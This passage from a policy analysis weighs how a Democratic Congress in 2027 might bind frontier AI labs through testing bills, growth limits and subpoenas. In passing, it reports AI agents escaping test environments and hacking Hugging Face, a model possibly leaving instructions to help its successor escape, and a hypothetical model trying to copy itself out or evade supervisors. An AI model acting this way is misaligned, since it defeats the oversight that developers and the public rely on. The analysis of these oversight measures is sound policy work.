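The freeze's effect is harder to judge. Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf gives the movement some of the credit. But the talks began ten months before the House vote, so that credit belongs more to the marches and petitions than to the resolution. Congress had a more direct effect in 1985, when it capped the MX at 50 missiles and barred tests of an antisatellite weapon against targets in space. It put those limits into defense and spending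 bills that Reagan needed.

Congress failed to ban human cloning even though President George W. Bush wanted to sign a ban. The House voted for one by 265 to 162 in July 2001 and by 241 to 155 in February 2003, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. Almost every senator opposed cloning a baby, but the House bills also outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, which a rival Senate bill would have permitted. Neither side had 60 votes and neither gave way, so Congress did not ban even the cloning of babies. In 2013 scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos, which would have been a crime under the House bills.

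The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar weakness. Many members might vote to ban a machine that could destroy humanity, but the bill also bans systems with precursor traits that useful products already have. Dave Weldon, the House sponsor of the cloning ban, succeeded with a narrower measure. He added a provision to a 2004 spending law to stop the patent office from issuing patents on human organisms, and Congress made it permanent in 2011.

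Newton compares AI with social media. According to Newsroom America's summary of his column, many members of Congress wanted to regulate the platforms after the 2016 election, but Congress never produced meaningful regulation and left the job mainly to judges and juries. The lawsuits continue, and state attorneys general from both parties took Meta to court in San Francisco over features they say addict children, according to Semafor's *The year tech started losing*. Newton's verdict is slightly harsh. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok, though Trump put off enforcing it, and in 2025 Trump signed one that makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. But each law dealt with a single company or a single abuse.

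The more worrying precedent for Democrats is from 2022, when they held both chambers and the White House. Pallone's committee approved his bill to protect personal data by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden many state privacy laws, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's protections. Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also withheld her support, mainly because she thought its enforcement was too weak. The bill never reached the floor of either chamber. Pallone and Cantwell are about to lead the same two committees, and whether federal law should override state laws is again in dispute.

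Only the freeze faced a hostile president. The cloning and privacy bills failed because their supporters could not agree on how far to go. The skeptical argument should therefore give more weight to Democratic divisions, which usually get less attention than the veto because they are harder to see.

### Could a failed bill still matter?

The main reply to the skeptics is that a failed bill can prepare the way for a later law. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in health and transportation to learn how issues reach the top of the government's agenda. He found that ideas usually circulate for years before Congress acts on them. Advocates introduce bills and hold hearings to get people used to an idea, a process he called "softening up". When a crisis or an election creates an opportunity to act, those with a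 proposal ready have an advantage.

Family leave followed this pattern. President George H. W. Bush vetoed bills to guarantee unpaid leave in 1990 and 1992, and President Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993. But passing a bill that gets vetoed does not always help it become law later. President Obama vetoed a Republican repeal of his health care law in January 2016. When Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers in 2017, they could not agree on a replacement, and the repeal failed in the Senate. When a veto is certain, a party can pass a bill without settling its hardest disagreements. Even if vetoed AI bills led to a law under the next president, it would come too late to bind the labs before the 2028 election, because that president would not take office until January 2029.

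A bill might work faster by changing what counts as moderate. Mandatory testing looks mild next to a permanent ban and 20-year prison sentences. The sociologist Herbert Haines found something similar in the civil rights movement, where outside funding for moderate organizations rose as radical groups became more prominent in the 1960s. But an extreme proposal can also discredit milder ones if opponents persuade people that testing is the first step toward a ban.

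Much of the Democratic activity began too early for the ban bill to have prompted it. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) appeared on 8 June, almost three months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and the FRONTIER draft also came out in June. Marcus had already urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency.

Several proposals followed soon after the ban bill. By 9 October, Cantwell had published her framework, and Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs had described a bill for a standard-setting agency and an "emergency switch" that would let the government shut down models. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of House Energy and Commerce, had also said he would support a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

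Hashim and Irwin explained the Democratic proposals differently. In their account, Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing after the election, either the FRONTIER Act or one that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on, and wanted alternatives ready. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July could explain the interest in shutdown powers. Roll Call noted that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause when Sanders and Casar released their text.

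The strongest sign of a shift is how moderates now present themselves. Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is starting a caucus on AI safety with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides complained to Newsweek that Washington too often frames the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. His "smart, targeted solutions" can pass for a middle way partly because someone has proposed a ban. Sen. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a state Trump won in 2024, has also called for a pause. Neither Whitesides nor Slotkin credits the ban bill, however, and the labs' own warnings may have done more to persuade them.

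The clearest evidence of the ban bill's influence so far is the "skinny" version by its own sponsor, Casar, which takes one item from it. Khanna's planned ban on "recursive AI" is weaker evidence, because he was preparing it within a week of the bill's release and had probably started before he saw the text.

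## The view that Congress can pass a binding law in 2027

The optimists expect Congress to pass a testing law rather than the ban bill. The law would make labs submit their most powerful models for testing and let the government stop the dangerous ones. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had published three proposals of this kind, one with a Republican sponsor.

### The optimists' case

Hashim made his forecast the morning after the election, when Democrats were still only projected to win 56 Senate seats. He reasoned that majorities of that size would leave Democrats with much less need to compromise. They would have to win over four Republican senators, which he expected to be easier than before because such a heavy defeat would embolden Republicans to vote against Trump. The law he had in mind would set strict safety standards, require labs to submit their most powerful models for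 testing and approval, and override fewer state laws than the original FRONTIER Act. He thought it might also be possible to include strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model does even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Hashim's reasons for thinking Trump might sign are more speculative. Trump "hates losing" and might dismiss the advisers who had given him bad advice. AI companies would soften their opposition to avoid upsetting Congress and to prepare for a possible Democratic president. Public concern about AI would keep growing. Hashim conceded that nothing is certain with Trump.

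The point about compromise holds fully only in the House, where Democrats can pass a bill by themselves. In the Senate, even the four Republicans who are easiest to persuade may want a lot in return.

Rep. Lori Trahan, who sponsors one of the three bills, argues that Democrats cannot leave AI regulation to the next president. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she points out that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one case. She concludes that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Hashim, however, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races. A bill can pass without a mandate if enough members believe voters care about the subject. But a senator who thinks voters mainly dislike data centers could satisfy them by restricting data centers without regulating AI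 models.

Her argument about timing is better. She writes that the risks will not wait for the election and that the next president "will inherit whatever foundation Congress builds". A testing office that opens in 2027 could have staff and working methods by 2029, while one created in 2029 would start from nothing. This is a good reason for Democrats to accept an imperfect law and improve it later, but it would hold even if the law changed nothing at the labs before November 2028. It therefore does not show that a law would bind the labs by then.

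Trahan also says that experience has debunked the warning that rules would give China the lead. California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) has applied since January 2026, and many of the world's top AI companies are still there. That law makes labs publish safety plans and report incidents. Its record is reassuring about laws of that kind, but it is little evidence about the effects of a law that let the government block a model's release.

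### How the bills got stronger

Six months earlier, the leading bipartisan proposal was much weaker. On 4 June, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also dealt with cybersecurity, worker training and layoffs. That same week, Trump had signed an executive order inviting labs to submit their models for a voluntary 30-day review. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors argued that Congress should create a single national framework to protect Americans and support innovation.

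The draft's rules for labs closely followed state laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft's rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban bill's pause would begin at 10^25. The 10,000 chips that could reach 10^25 operations in twelve days would need almost four months to reach 10^26.

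Large developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private auditor, to check every six months whether their precautions were adequate. They would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone might be about to die or suffer serious injury. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation. Attorneys general could have asked a court to stop a violation, but no official would have had the power to switch off a dangerous model.

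The draft pleased few of the groups that wanted regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal" because it would override state laws in favor of federal testing arrangements that did not exist yet (Gizmodo, *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described it as the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

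*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identified a different loophole. The duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded lab with no product to sell, could have trained a frontier model without being subject to them.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, as news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped. The stated purpose of *The FRONTIER Act*, in the House text, was federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. It closed the revenue loophole by applying its basic duties to anyone who trained a model above the threshold, and reserved the heaviest duties for about five companies. Labs would have 72 hours to report an incident. They would have to report a loss of control, or a model's attempt to deceive its developer, even if nobody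 was harmed.

The main addition was a stop order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a fresh finding. Fines rose to $10 million per violation per day, so a lab that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. Willful violations would be crimes.

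The July bill was weaker than the June draft in some respects. It dropped whistleblower protections. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or did $1 billion of damage, so it would not cover a model that did the same harm in many small incidents. It also made the stop order the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over catastrophic risk. The sponsors narrowed preemption to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but those rules are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

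In September, some senators were pushing for something stronger. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

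On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent senators a list of minimum demands. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory testing by independent evaluators, and a guarantee that states could still go further than Congress.

Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework followed in October. It would use both officials and outside experts, which puts it between the FRONTIER Act's private auditors and a system where officials do the testing themselves. Her proposed "constant oversight" also implies monitoring models during development, not just checking them once before release. Her framework matters more than most because she will probably chair the Commerce Committee, where she could decide which bill gets a vote.

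*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October. Hashim found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

### The three December bills

Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) Act on 19 November. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, and Trahan published her revision of the FRONTIER Act around the same time.

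Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which goes further than Hashim had predicted a month earlier. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens to a model that fails.

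| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the labs | Independent organizations | Independent evaluators, with embedded access at the largest labs |
| Main checkpoint | Before internal use and before release | Before release | No license needed; evaluators have access inside the lab |
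| What a model must satisfy | Safety standards set by the government | The conditions for a license | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce secretary can block release or issue an emergency halt | Government can refuse approval | Government can order corrections or a pause |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strictest of them. Government employees would work inside the labs and test each frontier model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

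Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help victims like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July. OpenAI never told its agents to break in, but that would not be a defense. If victims can sue, this part of the law would depend less on the administration's willingness to enforce it.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said the bill would include civil penalties and called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later.

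The MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That makes the bill less radical than it sounds, and Trump might accept it more easily because it resembles his own system. Putting the practice into law would also make it harder for him or a later president to abandon.

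Schiff had given some of his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He thought that placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that only legislation could make all the companies accept them.

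The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Trahan says it would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest labs and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. A near miss might be a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer and failed because an engineer happened to notice. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer had not done enough to reduce a catastrophic risk. That condition is easier to meet than July's, which required the secretary to find that a catastrophe was imminent. Near-miss reports would also give officials more evidence for such a decision.

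### The power to limit growth

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address both this and "pacing", or control over how fast AI advances. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing advanced models, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on the resources they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to maintain a set level of "meaningful human oversight".

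A bound on capabilities would work something like a speed limit. Suppose a lab's models double their score on an agreed measure every six months, a fourfold gain per year. The lab expects that automating its research will cut the doubling time to two months, a 64-fold gain per year. If the bound is a fourfold gain per year, the lab may still automate its research, but its models would reach the limit in four months and the lab would have to hold them at that level for the other eight.

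There is no agreed measure of how fast AI models improve. They can improve quickly at mathematics and slowly at planning, and a lab could stay within the limit on the tests CAISI had chosen while its models improved much faster at everything else. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power a lab spends on research, are easier to check, because an evaluator inside the company can read its records. But an input limit that was tight in 2027 could be loose a year later, for the same reason that the ban bill's computing threshold would go out of date.

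The word "specify" also matters, because if each company proposes its own bound, it will want a generous one, and the power will achieve little unless CAISI can reject the proposal. The provision on human oversight gives companies less room to set lenient limits for themselves. CAISI could require people to choose the experiments, for example, or to approve every change to the next model's training. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

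Casar seems to want something close to this from his "skinny bill". The limits would apply to the lab's own conduct, so its customers could keep using its models.

### A lab that wants to automate its research

A hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers has just trained its best model. It doesn't plan to sell the model, but wants it to do 90 percent of the researchers' work, including designing the next model. Whether the government could intervene would depend heavily on which bill had become law.

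With the SAFE AI Act in full effect, government evaluators would test the model before the lab could use it. If the model failed to meet the safety standards, the lab could not lawfully use it. If it passed, CAISI could still require human approval for each experiment or limit how fast the lab's models improved. The lab might then keep 300 researchers to supervise the model, instead of the 100 it had planned. During the Act's first 18 months, however, the government would have to rely on the secretary's emergency orders.

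The MONITOR Act would have less effect on this plan, because its main requirement is approval before release and this lab is not releasing anything. In the announcement that Targeted News Service carried, Schiff promised oversight of the most advanced "AI development". The government's power to block dangerous models might extend to internal use, but officials would have to decide to use it. The lab would not need a license to begin, and it could wait months before applying, by which time it could have a much more capable model designed by the first model.

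Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the independent evaluators would probably learn of the plan early because they would already have access to the lab. If the model tried to evade its supervisors and failed, the lab would have to report the attempt as a near miss. The government could then order a correction, such as better monitoring, or pause the model if the lab was not controlling a catastrophic risk. The lab would reply that its precautions were adequate. Without a binding federal standard, officials would have to win that argument case by case while the model kept working.

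The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing, since a lab needs approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act requires labs to test and disclose, but lets them proceed unless they receive a stop order. None of the three bills is a prohibition like the ban bill, though the SAFE AI Act could come closest in practice, because CAISI could forbid a lab to automate its research and could set very low limits on growth. CAISI could also set the limits too high to affect any lab. Congress would be leaving the decision to an agency, whose next head could reverse it.

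### Objections and replies

The sponsors disagree about whether officials should do the testing. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot yet say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Much of the strongest independent work comes from small organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access the labs grant them. A law that required labs to use licensed verifiers would attract money and talent to the field.

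This is a good argument for paying many people to invent tests, but a weaker one for letting private firms decide whether a model passes, because a verifier without a reliable test cannot certify a model any better than an official can. A verifier paid by a lab also has a reason to keep the lab happy. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Government evaluators would not have the same conflict of interest, but the labs pay far better than the civil service and could hire them away.

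The main objection to Trahan's bill is that it sets no binding standards. The first demand in the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation was for the government to set the rules, which the bill does not do. Trahan answers that officials could order corrections and pauses, so a lab could not rely on a lax safety plan it had written for itself. That is a real improvement on the June draft. The July version also gave the new office no money and no power to demand documents. Trahan now says that oversight is "only as strong as the people and tools behind it", which suggests that she sees the problem.

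The MONITOR Act would require a license at release, which may be too late if the most dangerous work happens inside the lab. Schiff's independent monitors would help if they could examine models the company does not intend to sell.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. When Beyer released the outline, he said Congress must act swiftly but also "get it right", and the emergency orders are meant to cover the wait. The powers over growth are also a problem because companies cannot know what limits CAISI will set or how often it will change them, even though Maloy promised them "clear rules". Jacobs regards that flexibility as a strength because the law could adapt as the technology changed. Both views have merit, and the bill would be easier to defend if it said what evidence would justify a tighter limit.

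The most serious objection to the optimists' view is that Democrats lost Republican support as they strengthened their bills. Three Republicans backed the FRONTIER Act in July: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana. Its Democratic backers included Scott Peters, the moderate who thought the AI debate was too populist, so other moderate Democrats may also accept a stop order. The revised bill has no Republican sponsor, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. Maloy is the only Republican on any of the three December bills, and she sits in the House, so no Republican senator has signed on to any of them.

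Optimists can point to the Senate draft from September. If it came from the same bipartisan talks that Gold described, some Republican senators were willing to discuss a power to block models even before their party lost the election. But that draft would have overridden state laws, and the December bills would not. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state rules. In November, Hashim forecast a bill with narrower preemption, so he expected Democrats to concede something on this point. A law in 2027 is therefore more likely to combine the stop order, which both parties have supported, with some limit on what states can do than to resemble any of the three December bills.

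## The view that Congress can press the labs without passing a law

In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. Democrats also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson could make that happen, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. On 3 January 2027, Democrats take over the committees and gain the power to compel answers, which they can use even if Trump vetoes every AI bill they pass.

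Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader on 19 November that "meeting this moment requires more than just legislation" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The argument for pressing the labs without a law is that they have information they want to keep secret, and customers, investors, courts and voters may react once it is public.

### What a committee could demand

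A committee can subpoena documents or testimony. Documents are usually the better place to start, because people wrote them before they knew Congress would read them. At an AI lab, they might include a researcher's warning that a model was not ready for release, test results for a model the company uses privately, or incident records.

Fifty-one House Democrats have already signed letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked both companies for their security logs and transcripts (Mack, 2026, *Dem senator presses OpenAI, Anthropic for answers in AI hacking probe*). Logs could show when a lab first had a chance to notice the escape, and transcripts could show what the agents were trying to do. But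 these were requests, so the companies can answer them selectively.

At a public hearing, each member usually gets about five minutes to question a witness, which is not enough to corner a well-prepared chief executive. In a deposition, a committee lawyer can question a witness under oath for hours, usually in private, and ask about the company's emails. The lawyer could ask an engineer when she first reported a problem, whom she told and what her manager did about it. Depositions also let a committee question people who would never appear at a televised hearing, such as the staff who run a lab's safety tests.

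A committee could learn the most by investigating how labs privately use unreleased models. If a lab automates its research with a model it never sells, Congress may not know that the model exists. A committee could demand the model's test results and the company's records of how much work the model does. The sponsors of the December bills could then base their rules on what labs are doing now.

A committee's questions must serve a legislative purpose, which is easy to show while several AI bills are pending. A company cannot refuse to answer by invoking the Fifth Amendment, because the protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals. It has no legal right to withhold trade secrets either, although committees often agree to keep them confidential. Google DeepMind is harder to reach because its headquarters are in London. Congress cannot compel a British researcher in Britain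 to testify, but it can demand documents from Google in California.

### When a lab refuses

Most subpoena disputes end in an agreement about what the company will produce and when. If a lab refuses, the committee can vote to hold it in contempt and ask the full chamber to act.

The chamber can refer the refusal for criminal prosecution. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanor that carries between one and twelve months in prison. By law, the US attorney for the District of Columbia has a duty to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has long insisted that it may decline. It prosecuted two Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, for defying the House inquiry into the attack of 6 January 2021, and each served four months. It declined to prosecute two others, Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino.

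Until January 2029, Trump's appointees will decide whether to prosecute, so a lab on good terms with the White House has little to fear from a criminal referral before the election. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive who defied a subpoena in 2027 could face a less friendly Justice Department in 2029, unless Trump had pardoned them. Each chamber can also arrest people itself, but neither has used that power since the 1930s.

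The other route is a civil lawsuit, in which a judge orders the lab to comply and can fine it for each day it refuses. Congress can sue without the Justice Department's approval. A 1978 law lets the Senate bring such cases in the federal district court in Washington. A lab is much easier to compel this way than a cabinet secretary, because the law covers private companies and individuals but excludes federal officials who refuse in their official capacity, unless their objection is purely personal.

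The Senate first has to vote for the lawsuit, and Republicans may try to filibuster. In April 2024 the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo refused to comply with a subpoena from the Democratic-led Judiciary Committee. Reporters generally assumed that enforcing it would need 60 votes, and Democrats, who had 51 seats, never tried to enforce it. In the House a simple majority can authorize a lawsuit. The House has no equivalent of the 1978 law, but judges have allowed it to sue under general federal law, mostly in cases against officials. Democrats would therefore find it easier to start a case in the House, but would have a stronger legal basis for one in the Senate.

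The best precedent for a case against a lab is Backpage, a website for classified ads. In October 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed its records on how it screened ads for sex trafficking. The chief executive refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and in August 2016 a judge ordered the company to comply. The subcommittee eventually received more than a million pages. Cases involving federal officials have taken much longer.

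| Whom Congress pursued | Subpoena | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage, a private company | October 2015 | Court order, August 2016 | 10 months |
| Harriet Miers, former White House counsel | June 2007 | Testimony after a settlement, June 2009 | 2 years |
| Don McGahn, former White House counsel | April 2019 | Testimony after a settlement, June 2021 | Just over 2 years |
| Eric Holder, attorney general | October 2011 | Settlement over documents, May 2019 | 7 years and 7 months |

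If a Senate committee subpoenaed a lab on 1 February 2027 and the case moved as fast as the Backpage case, the court order would come in early December 2027. The Backpage subcommittee published its findings five months after its court order, so a public report on the lab would appear in May 2028, almost six months before the election. That leaves little room for delay, and a large lab could afford more lawyers than Backpage, while a Senate vote on an AI company would not be unanimous. A lab might also try to outlast the House, whose subpoenas expire when the new Congress begins in January 2029.

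The administration could also step in to block a subpoena to a lab. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the government had asked for its help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Ford administration sued to stop it on national security grounds. The appeals court twice declined to rule for either side and pushed them to negotiate. Trump's lawyers could make a similar argument about the results of classified tests that a lab had run with the government, but it would be harder to make about a lab's own emails.

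### Nominees

The Senate's power to reject nominees affects the labs only through the agencies those nominees would run. Confirmation takes a simple majority, so Democrats can block a new commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, or a new head of the office that licenses chip exports. They can also ask for commitments in return for their votes. In 1973 the Senate Judiciary Committee made Elliot Richardson promise to appoint an independent prosecutor for Watergate before he was confirmed as attorney general. Democrats might similarly require a nominee for commerce secretary to promise that CAISI would share its test results with Congress.

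Richardson kept his promise, but President Nixon had the prosecutor fired five months later. Trump can get around the Senate more simply by using acting officials, who can usually fill a vacancy for 210 days, and for longer while a nomination is pending. Blocking nominees can also fail. Sen. Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions in 2023 to protest a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions, but gave up with the policy still in place. The power to block nominees is useful when the president badly wants a particular person in a particular job, and Democrats cannot count on that at an agency that matters to the labs.

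### The Nvidia hearings

In late 2026, while Republicans still ran both chambers, Congress used several of these powers on Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips the labs use to train their models. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance had pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues.

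House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked about smuggling, Megaspeed, and Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, list what lawmakers learned. Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He told Sen. Andy Kim that it was hard to know who ended up using the chips because "they're not my customers". He disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

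The documents were more exact than the testimony. On 19 November Rep. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released government licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted China shipments of the H200, the chip Trump had agreed to let it sell there.

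Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the committee that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence and had deployed a technology to help detect smuggled chips. The board had also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The prospect of testifying may have hurried these changes, but Nvidia had plenty of other reasons to make them. It had lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and its board had opened its own investigation. The Commerce Department also issued a rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, more than two weeks before Huang answered any questions in Congress.

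The inquiry is continuing. The committee's chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said in his opening statement that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Sen. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wants to subpoena the board. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The Senate could have used the 1978 law against Huang, but not against Lutnick if he defied his subpoena on the administration's instructions. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, so a criminal referral would probably not have led to a prosecution.

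A lab could expect a less united committee than Huang faced. Republicans questioned him as harshly as Democrats did, and Scott said, "We are of one mind when it comes to US national security." An inquiry into whether a lab ignored its own safety staff would lack the concern about China that united the two parties. Republicans might still join an inquiry into an AI agent that hacked an American company.

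### What the new chairs have promised

Incoming chairs have promised many investigations, but they have been more specific about corruption and Nvidia than about AI safety. Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that someone would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for them, according to Lau and colleagues. Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit news site, keeps a running list of such statements in Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). The list has a category for AI companies, but the promises from 22 and 23 November all concerned Nvidia. Jeffries, for example, announced a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department.

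Rep. Robert Garcia of California, who will probably chair the House Oversight Committee, said that any chief executive who was "ripping off the American people" should "lawyer up", as quoted in MPR News' *White House confronts Democrats over planned probes, claiming possible ‘criminality’* (2026). But the inquiries he described were mainly into Trump's family and administration.

Sen. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut will chair the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that pursued Backpage. On 5 November he wrote to companies and agencies that had not cooperated with his inquiries and gave them until 4 January 2027 to produce records. After that he would consider "alternative measures" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses*, 2026). The recipients included every publicly known donor to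 Trump's White House ballroom, among them Google and Meta. Blumenthal (2026) wants to know whether, in return, the administration gave donors contracts, dropped lawsuits against them or did not enforce regulations. His inquiry could expose a lab's dealings with the administration but would reveal little about how safe its models are.

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes a more direct inquiry, in which members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company's models had breached Hugging Face. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats have also pressed the White House for an AI framework it had kept secret. If a lab has a copy, a committee could demand it from the lab, although the administration might sue to stop that, as the executive branch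 did in the AT&T case.

The White House has started to push back. Its counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia in November that investigations meant to frighten officials "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Days later a US attorney in Texas posted a letter threatening to investigate Blumenthal over one of his inquiries. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for their legislative work, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said his department will keep cooperating with Congress. The threats are more likely to take up the committees' time than to stop them, but that would still help a lab that wants to avoid scrutiny.

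### The dispute over a new committee

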